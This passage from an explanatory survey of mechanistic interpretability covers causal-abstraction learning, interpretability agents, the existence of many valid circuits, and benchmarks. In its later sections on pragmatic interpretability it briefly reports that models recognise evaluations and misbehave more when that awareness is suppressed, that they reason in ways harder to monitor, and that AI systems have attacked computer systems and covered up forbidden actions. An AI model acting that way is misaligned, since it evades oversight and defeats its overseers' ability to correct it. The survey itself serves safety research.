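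For example, a + b could not replace a + 2b as the first factor. D depends on A and B only through that factor, so if both sums worked, D would stay the same whenever either sum did. We could reach any values of a and b by alternating between changes that keep a + 2b fixed and changes that keep a + b fixed, so D would never respond to A or B.

The factors also form a causal model. Suppose neuron D is twice the first factor, neuron F equals the second, and a third factor is the sum of D and F. By substitution, the third factor is twice the first plus the second, and the neurons drop out of the equation. Setting D to 5 in the detailed model then corresponds to making the third factor equal 5 plus the second in the factor model. Saulus and colleagues prove that this translation works for every intervention that sets low-level variables to constants. The factor model is therefore a causal abstraction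 of the detailed one, although nobody proposed it.

### Recovering known factors

The method learns the graph and the equations together. It predicts each variable from the factors that affect it, with constraints against loops, missing anchors and too many connections.

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on random systems with known factors. The systems had 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, and all had anchors. The researchers supplied the correct number of factors and let the method use linear or non-linear equations to match the true ones. The training data combined passive observations with interventions on one to three variables at a time.

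They scored each result by matching learned factors with true ones and averaging the absolute correlations. The average score was 0.83 across 13 settings where the theory allows perfect linear recovery. Mixtures of the true factors also correlate with the true factors, so the scores need a baseline. In six of these settings, the learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93, while randomly rotated versions of the true factors scored between 0.64 and 0.70.

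Even in an easy setting, with 16 variables, linear equations and no noise, the learned factors were still partly mixed. They contained all the information about the true factors, since a linear regression could reconstruct the true factors from them perfectly, but the average correlation between matched pairs of learned and true factors was only 0.88.

Adding interventions made little difference in the one setting that allows a direct comparison. With 64 variables, the score was 0.83 from observations alone and 0.81 from observations and interventions together. When all the equations were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, partly because the theory then permits any reversible change to a factor's values. A measure that accounts for curved relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

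### Divisibility by 6

The more interesting test used five small neural networks trained to recognise multiples of 6 below one million. Each had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and was almost always right. A person might do this task by checking whether the last digit is even and whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3.

Saulus and colleagues recorded all 96 neurons in 200,000 ordinary runs. They added 48,000 runs in which they set one neuron to a value it had taken on another input. They tried two and three factors and reported results for three. They gave the method no concepts such as "even", but people chose the concepts for scoring the result.

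The score measures dependence on a scale from 0 to 1 and allows for curved relationships. It averaged 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for three irrelevant ones, which were divisibility by 5, 7 and 11. The best scores for individual concepts are more informative:

| Concept | Best score for any learned factor |
|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 |
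| Sum of the digits | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (irrelevant) | 0.14 |

Even the three highest of these average only 0.58, so 0.72 gives too favourable an impression. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that recorded only whether the number was even would still score about 0.45 for divisibility by 6. The results clearly show that one factor tracks evenness. The evidence for divisibility by 3 is much weaker, and the sum of the digits scores hardly better than an irrelevant concept.

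Saulus and colleagues point out that a low score may mean that the method missed the concept or that the network uses another strategy that works below one million. Their scores show only that factors and concepts vary together. Testing the abstraction would require intervening on the factors inside the network, which they leave to future work.

The theorems don't settle the matter either, because this network violates their assumptions. The digits affect many first-layer neurons but are not among the 96 variables, so causal sufficiency fails. The activations are exact functions of the digits, which also undermines faithfulness.

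The network's wiring also has a factorisation that doesn't describe the arithmetic. Every neuron in one layer feeds into every neuron in the next, so one factor could stand between the first and second layers, and another between the second and third. This satisfies the anchor assumption and matches the wiring exactly, but each factor would have to carry everything its layer passes on. It would also need 128 connections between neurons and factors, whereas the researchers' sparsity limit allows about 57 for three factors. The limit and the use of a single number for each factor together force the method to compress the computation, but people still choose how much detail to keep.

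Compression can also merge network states that have different effects, as total cholesterol does with HDL and LDL. Xia and Bareinboim treat the merged value as a probability distribution over the original ones. In their example, one cheap insurance plan leads to an approved claim 90% of the time and another 10%, so the effect of "a cheap plan" is an average that depends on how often a company sells each. This average is 74% at one company and 26% at the other. A learned factor could need similar treatment.

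### What earlier methods required

Earlier methods for learning abstractions required more human input. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, condense a detailed simulation into a few causes of a target phenomenon that the user chooses. The method learns from shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable instead of fixing its value, and looks for a high-level cause whose changes explain changes in the target. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends the approach to non-linear relationships, but the user still defines the target in advance.

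A different approach learns the translation between two levels that someone has already described, which *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) does for linear systems. According to Saulus and colleagues, this method needs data or information about probability distributions from both levels, so it cannot start from a network alone. They consider a 2024 workshop paper by Zhu and others closest to their own because it also learns unknown high-level variables. Zhu's method requires linear models and shift interventions, and each low-level variable can belong to only one high-level variable.

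Saulus and colleagues removed more of the human input than their predecessors, but they demonstrated this on a network with 96 hidden neurons. Their method does not name the factors it finds, and its guarantees assume that the number of factors is correct. The researchers have not established what happens when that number is wrong.

### Agents that propose and test explanations

AI agents work on larger networks and return explanations in words. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, an agent that explains circuits someone else has located. For each component, HYVE runs code to observe the activations, proposes a role, and designs an intervention to test that proposal. If the test refutes it, HYVE tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

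In one task, a small transformer reports what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". HYVE observed that the first MLP behaved differently on "x" than on other symbols, and proposed that this MLP detects "x". HYVE then swapped the MLP's activations between the two kinds of symbol. The output shifted as if the symbols had changed, which supported the proposal.

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small transformers with known algorithms and 163 labelled components. The agent chose one of five categories for each component, described its role in words, and worked out the overall task:

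| Language model | Correct category | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task | Correct task without validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 60% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 24% |

Always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The last column comes from a version of HYVE that skipped the interventions. It shows that an agent can often describe a task correctly without any causal test, so a correct description is poor evidence that the agent found out how the network works.

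A comparison with Claude Code, a general coding agent, supports the same point. On 31 of the tasks, Claude Code identified the overall task as often as HYVE did when both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it performed a causal intervention in only 15 of those cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

Skipping causal tests matters more when misleading clues are common. Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on ten components of Llama-3-8B that seemed to help it add three numbers, though some had little causal effect. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HYVE explained eight correctly and two partly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, HYVE explained only one correctly, because it often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes. Other failures on the benchmark were ordinary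 programming errors. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests of its hypotheses, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

Agents can also search for individual features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which a user names a topic and an agent finds features that respond to it. To test an explanation of a feature, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then revises the explanation up to four times. One feature was first labeled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

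A revised explanation ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. But each original was ranked against four revisions, so if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The figures alone therefore do not show that revising helped. The ranking also depends on what activates a feature, not on what the network does with it. An optional test measures the effect of changing the feature, but by default it does not affect the ranking.

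Tigges and colleagues use a more demanding check on their agents' descriptions of neurons. A model used a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do with a badly wrong description, but like the 12-text test, it tests what activates the neuron rather than what the neuron causes.

### Whose hypothesis is it?

The user of such an agent doesn't have to supply a hypothesis, but the agent may still be using one that people wrote down. For example, *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built to run interpretability research from hypothesis to experiment. The system draws its ideas from a collection of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a wider database of 43 million papers, and people set its objective and criteria for success.

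Mechanist investigated how Pythia-1B responds to prompts that give someone's mistaken belief about a fact the model knows, such as where a football final takes place. It ranked the model's attention heads by importance and tested them by setting their output to zero. Zeroing one head cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, with little effect on general text prediction. Zeroing three others cut accuracy on questions about the fact from 78% to 21%, but raised accuracy on questions about the person's belief to 100%.

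These results are causal, wherever the hypothesis came from, though the names given to the heads are less certain. Wang and colleagues call the group of three "personal-belief" heads, but the result would look much the same if the heads merely stopped the model from repeating the place named in the prompt. If the model repeated that place every time once the heads were removed, it would always be right about the person's belief and usually wrong about the fact. Further prompts could test which description is right, for example by mentioning a wrong place without attributing it to anyone.

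The influence of human work can also be hidden. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuit-analysis tasks that people had already studied. The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. But when asked about the indirect-object circuit, Claude listed the heads and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task.

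Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, but its resistance to moderate noise could reflect either memory or an ability to detect the pattern despite the noise.

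Agents can also correct earlier researchers' descriptions of a model. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Scoring the agent against the published description would have counted its result as a mistake.

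They therefore propose a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's predictions, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' between 0.02 and 0.21. The test can support a claim that two heads do the same job, but it cannot show whether the agent described that job correctly.

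An algorithm that an agent remembers from a paper is as well supported as one it invents, if both pass the same sound causal test. But an agent trained on human explanations may never propose an algorithm that no person has described, such as the Fourier strategy for modular addition before researchers worked it out. Khan and colleagues' benchmark reduces the risk of memorisation by using unfamiliar circuits, but its tasks, such as counting and sorting, come from programs people wrote. High scores on it therefore do not show that an agent can find an unfamiliar algorithm.

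Agents also make it easy to try many hypotheses, which raises the chance that a wrong one passes. If each of 20 wrong explanations has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. HYVE stops after three attempts, but the same agent proposes the explanation, designs the test and judges the result, so one mistaken idea can affect all three. Fresh inputs and a test designed by someone else would reduce both problems.

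## Checking whether the explanation is the only one

When an explanation passes a sound causal test, a rival might pass it too. Researchers seldom look for rivals, and papers often refer to "the" circuit for a task as if there could be only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests this assumption by training networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation of a certain kind, then counting how many meet the field's own standards.

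### All the explanations of one network

Their main example was a network that computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute XOR, for instance:

- the not-both formula, (A or B) and not (A and B)
- the one-alone formula, (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | Not-both formula | A and not B | B and not A | One-alone formula |
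|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas give the same output in every row, so nobody can tell them apart by checking a network's answers, but they predict different results for interventions. Suppose we copy one intermediate value from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1). In the not-both formula, copying "A and B" changes the output from 0 to 1, because "A or B" is still 1. In the one-alone formula, both intermediate values are 0 in both runs, so copying either one changes nothing.

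The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the researchers searched it in two directions. They first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate such as "and" or "or". A reading sets a cutoff for each neuron and treats activations above it as 1 and those below as 0. It is consistent if each neuron's value follows from the values of the neurons that feed into it. There were 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all.

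In the other direction, they started with two candidate algorithms and tried to place the intermediate values of each in every group of neurons. They counted a placement as perfect if swapping those neurons' values between any two runs produced the output that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm. A shortage of data can't explain these numbers, because XOR has only four possible inputs, varied only by random noise that the researchers added.

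### How different the rivals are

The paper's appendix lists some of the rival explanations for another XOR network, in which one circuit has 24 consistent readings. The cutoffs imply that two of the circuit's neurons have similar activations, which are high when both inputs are 0, low when both are 1, and in between otherwise. Such a neuron computes "not both" if its cutoff is low and "neither" if its cutoff is high. The circuit needs one neuron of each kind. In 12 of the readings, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other 12 the roles are reversed.

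If explanations could use variables with three values, they could describe both neurons as counting how many inputs are 1, and this disagreement would disappear. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from choosing to describe everything with logic gates.

Some of the rival algorithms are also nearly the same. The researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four had perfect placements. One was the not-both formula, and another was "not (both or neither)", which is the same idea with some of the 0s and 1s relabelled. The other two were versions of these that check twice whether at least one input is 1. The disagreement about location is more substantial, because either of two neurons could stand for "A or B" in the not-both formula.

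The number of circuits is inflated too. If a perfect circuit leaves out five connections that make no difference in any combination, adding them back in every possible way gives 2⁵ = 32 perfect circuits. The 85 circuits include any such variants, as well as the whole network, which reproduces itself. The enumeration therefore shows that many explanations meet the usual criteria, but the network may contain far fewer distinct mechanisms.

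### Larger networks and more tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The search considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so the true numbers of readings are higher.

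Some growth is unavoidable because a larger network has more parts to combine. A network with two neurons in each hidden layer and one output has 10 connections, which can be combined in about a thousand ways. With five neurons in each hidden layer, it has 40 connections and about a trillion combinations.

Training a network on several tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations. The researchers kept three neurons in each hidden layer and trained networks to compute up to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly between one task and four, with no clear change after that. The researchers had expected a fall because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, which should reduce the number of explanations, but they also have far more neurons, which should increase it. We cannot tell from these experiments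 which effect is stronger.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list all its circuits, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that worked there. Combining any of these with all the earlier layers gives a circuit that works for the full network, so the full network has at least that many. But the part they searched had only ten units, counting its inputs and output. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the ambiguity persists with realistic images than that it persists in large networks. The researchers concede that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

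### When two mechanisms are both real

Several explanations of a behaviour can all be valid when a network has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. This is called overdetermination. Suppose a network has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and two neurons that both copy it, h₁ = x and h₂ = x. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. One researcher finds a circuit through h₁, and another finds one through h₂. Each circuit gives the right output when the other neuron is set to 0, so each is sufficient, but either researcher would be wrong to call theirs *the* mechanism.

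This problem differs from having too little data. The network that computed 2a + c seemed to compute a + b + c only because every test input had a = b, and one input where a and b differed would have exposed the error. In the network with two copies of x, both circuits are correct for x = 0 and x = 1, so no further input can rule out either one, and the solution is to describe both.

Interventions can reveal the second mechanism if someone thinks to combine them. As with the two attention heads that could each produce "Anna", disabling either neuron alone doesn't change the output, but setting both to 0 makes the output 0 for every x.

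### Ways to narrow the choice

The simplest way to choose between rival explanations is to prefer the smallest circuit, but this fails for h₁ and h₂, which are the same size. The Grenoble researchers found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit also assumes that networks don't use larger circuits than they need. If a network contains two mechanisms of different sizes, this rule selects only the smaller one.

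Another option, which works better for h₁ and h₂, is to require that the parts outside the circuit have no effect. Setting h₂ to 1 when x is 0 changes the output, so the circuit through h₁ must include h₂. Only a circuit that contains both neurons meets the requirement.

But the result depends on how one changes the excluded components. Hadad and colleagues' toy network outputs 1 if an odd number of its six components are 1. The component v1 gives the right answer by itself, and so do v2 and v4 together. For either circuit, the number of excluded components that are 1 is always even, so copying all of them at once from another run never changes the output, and both circuits pass. Changing the excluded components one at a time is stricter. Flipping v3 alone reverses the output, so both circuits fail, and the smallest circuit that passes contains every component except v6, which is always 0.

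The strict rule gives a single answer here, but that answer includes nearly everything. Most components in a language model probably have some small effect on most outputs, so a person would have to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

Richer interventions narrow the choice further. In one comparison, the Grenoble researchers' networks had an average of about 107,000 circuit readings but only about 10 perfect placements, which belonged to 2.7 algorithms on average. The XOR network in the appendix had 114,230 readings and 12 placements. The two searches did not consider the same candidates, so the difference does not measure exactly what swapping adds, but its size suggests that checking whether a reading is consistent is a much weaker test than swapping values between runs. Swapping still left several explanations, and it is informative only if the alignment map is restricted,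 because an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm pass.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Repeated searches can find different circuits when the examples or settings change. Researchers can also compare these circuits to see whether they do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether such differences reflect different mechanisms, using a task that requires copying from earlier in a sequence. After reading "A B C D", some other tokens, and then "A B C" again, the model should continue with "D".

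The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data. They ran ACDC, an automatic search that removes unneeded connections, on sequences from each band and on a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits were systematically larger for rare tokens than for common ones, so someone might have concluded that the models copy rare tokens by a different mechanism.

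Further tests gave no reliable evidence of that. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped with tokens from the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands showed that the activations were also interchangeable.

The shared core is the most useful of these results because it suggests that most of the differences between the circuits lie in optional connections. Separate mechanisms, each sufficient alone, could all have worked on every band without having much in common. According to the paper, several connections can each be dispensable because the computation can take other routes, so small differences in the inputs can change which of them a search keeps. Repeated searches within the same band also found different circuits.

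A negative result like this means little unless the tests could have found a difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct interventions showed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage for a circuit's own band only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The study did not look for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

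Test results also depend on which connections the test keeps. Suppose an attention head has 40 outgoing connections and the circuit includes two of them. Many evaluations keep all 40, including the 38 that the search did not select. On the copying task, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections also made the circuits' performance look similar. The paper recommends keeping only the selected connections and, when repeated searches disagree, retaining those that most of the searches find.

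### Comparing networks without explaining them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first specifying what that algorithm is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. By this standard, some of the rival XOR formulas are equivalent. For example, any network that computes "at least one and not both" also computes "not (both or neither)", since we need only relabel the 0s and 1s. The one-alone formula remains a rival, because a network could carry it out without computing "A and B" anywhere.

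Nobody can list every network that carries out an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva's method uses a sample:

1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit. These changes should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Measure how similar two models' activations are by how well a linear transformation can turn one set into the other.
3. Check whether each model is more similar to its own variant than to the other model, and repeat this many times.

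If the models use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time. Sun and Toneva call the score congruity and define it as 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which a model was closer to its own variant. Each round has two comparisons, so 10 rounds give 20. If a model was closer to its own variant in 10 of the 20, the score is 1 − |10/10 − 1| = 1. If this happened in 19 of the 20, the score is 1 − |19/10 − 1| = 0.1.

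They first tested the method on models whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and built 100 transformers for each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between models with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting models, so congruity also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

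Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work. However, the families also differ in design and training data, and either could make their activations less alike. A stronger test would compare models from one family that use different algorithms, as the experiment with lists did. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

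If the method is reliable, it could save a lot of work. Sun and Toneva suggest that people could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on this task and apply their explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They also use the method to compare tasks. In GPT-2, predicting a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence was more similar to identifying parts of speech than predicting an average token was. Such comparisons might help to break next-token prediction into simpler tasks.

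The method still needs an earlier explanation, because someone has to find a circuit before changing the components outside it. On the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had already found. If several circuits are valid, the choice of circuit determines which components are safe to change. The method also cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit a model. It can show only that they probably fit the other model too.

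### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether an explanation is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives evidence that rival explanations exist, but also presents the case for tolerating them. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, an explanation of a network might be good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does, even if it isn't the only one.

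The comparison with physics works only when the rival explanations imply the same result for every intervention someone might make. The circuits through h₁ and h₂ don't meet this condition, because a person who believes that h₁ is the whole mechanism will expect disabling it to stop the behaviour, and it won't. How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on the use. Someone can monitor for x by reading h₁ without knowing about h₂. Removing the behaviour requires finding both neurons, and guaranteeing that it cannot occur also requires ruling out a third neuron.

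Two leading laboratories have moved towards judging explanations by their usefulness. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for the real aim. One such task is to find a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

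They gave several reasons. Newer models behave in more safety-relevant ways, so there is more to study directly, but most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and act as agents. Progress on complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still left large reconstruction errors, which showed no sign of going away. Causal interventions also give unclear results because when someone disables one component of a network, others compensate. This self-repair is closely related to overdetermination.

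Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thinks it would have learned more by testing them on practical tasks sooner. For example, it had predicted that classifiers using a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but finds purpose-built datasets more useful once researchers know what they want to study. It regards ambitious work as one bet among several, and wants people to judge it by results on tasks too.

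Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests, but it was good at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with only a very incomplete understanding of the model. The result was useful, but the intervention itself may have caused some of the misaligned behaviour. The DeepMind team acknowledges that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty in this kind of work, so rival explanations remain a problem even when an explanation is judged by its usefulness.

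A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so the team has had to investigate why.

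Rival explanations matter a great deal in those investigations. If a model covered up an action, it might have done so to avoid correction, or because something in the prompt led it to imitate a character who hides things. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and a researcher who found evidence for one would still need to test the other.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders consist of one language model trained to describe an activation in words and another trained to reconstruct the activation from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Nobody supplies a hypothesis about what the activation means. But as with sparse autoencoders, accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation.

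The evidence for these descriptions is therefore mostly practical. They helped investigators discover that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the descriptions did better than those without. Agreement between independent methods is better evidence that a description is true than success on a benchmark, because an agent could succeed with a description that is only partly right.

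*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that judging methods by their usefulness tends to crowd out understanding. Methods that look inside a model take more resources than methods that only read its outputs, but both are judged by the same measures. The work that survives is therefore the work that scored well, which may not have produced understanding. The post also criticises natural language autoencoders, because users cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model-written description may contain fabricated details. The DeepMind team would answer the objection about usefulness by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for instance by requiring a prediction that could turn out false.

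Other researchers remain optimistic about finding the real mechanism. Cammarata, for example, wants people to study a network's own neurons, with AI agents running experiments at scale. This would remove the ambiguity that comes from choosing variables but leave other sources of ambiguity, since the Grenoble researchers also used the network's own neurons as variables and still found many explanations.

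In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against specific alternative computations and report their uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues consider identifiability critical to understanding why the field is prone to false discoveries and findings that generalise poorly. For the XOR network in the appendix, researchers following this proposal would report four formulas and 12 placements, and note that the formulas are nearly the same.

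## Testing methods on known answers and on networks with nothing to find

A search that reports four formulas and 12 placements may have missed mechanisms that exist or returned ones that don't. To measure how much a method misses, researchers run it on networks whose mechanism they already know. They also run it on null models, which are systems known to lack the mechanism, such as networks with random weights, and check how often it reports a mechanism that isn't there.

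### Networks with a known mechanism

One way to be sure what a network does is to write a program and turn it into weights. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, does this for transformers. It takes programs in a language called RASP, whose operations match things that attention heads and MLPs can do. For example, a program might report what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

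1. For each symbol, write 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise.
2. At each position, average these numbers over all positions so far.

A two-step program can compute, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Step 1 marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, so "x a x x" becomes 1, 0, 1, 1. Step 2 averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. An MLP can carry out step 1, and an attention head that attends equally to every position so far can carry out step 2. Anyone who tests a method on a network compiled from this program knows the right circuit in advance, and can count the connections the method missed or wrongly included.

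Most compiled weights are exactly zero, unlike trained weights. A setting that works best on compiled networks, such as replacing activations with zeros in ACDC, may therefore work less well on trained networks.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers that have known circuits but learned their weights through interchange intervention training. This method picks the units that should store a variable, then adjusts the weights until swapping those units' activations between inputs gives the right outputs. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the same kind of swap, but it keeps the weights fixed and searches for where the network stores the variable.

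The other units may still influence the output, so a strict version of the training also swaps units that have no role in the algorithm and penalises any change in the output. *InterpBench* found that the strict version produced networks that correctly carried out the compiled circuits, while the ordinary version did not. On these networks, ACDC found the true circuits much better than subnetwork probing, which learns which nodes or edges to keep. The difference between ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) with integrated gradients was not statistically significant.

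*InterpBench* treats failure on its networks as strong evidence against a method, on the grounds that a method that can't find these circuits won't find the ones in a large language model. Success is weaker evidence in a method's favor, because each network runs one small algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. Strict training also gives every step of the algorithm a fixed place in the network and suppresses the influence of everything else, so these networks don't test whether a method can handle a second mechanism that does the same job.

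### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Nobody knows the right circuit for an ordinary language model, so a benchmark has to measure something other than agreement with it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has one track that compares methods for finding circuits and another that compares methods for finding where a model stores a proposed variable. The tasks are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The variable track adds facts about cities. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the final scores come from private test examples.

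The circuit track scores a whole method instead of one circuit. The method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Each gets a circuit faithfulness score f(k), where k is the share of edges it may use, 0 matches the fully ablated network and 1 matches the intact one. Two measures summarise the results:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a method's circuits favor the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far they are from the full network on this measure, so lower is better. If the circuits scored 1 at every size, matching the full network, the method's CPR would be 1 and its CMD 0. If they scored 1.5 at every size, its CPR would rise to 1.5, but its CMD would worsen to 0.5.

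EAP with integrated gradients did best overall, in the version that interpolates between inputs instead of activations. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen edges. Taking replacement activations from contrasting inputs worked better than using average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark scores circuits using the same kind of replacement.

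They also trained a model with a known circuit for the indirect-object task, in the style of *InterpBench*. Here they could measure the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranked above a randomly chosen false one. The table compares this with the CMD on the same task in GPT-2 Small:

| Method | True edge ranked above false edge (higher is better) | CMD in GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
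| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, contrasting inputs | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP, contrasting inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

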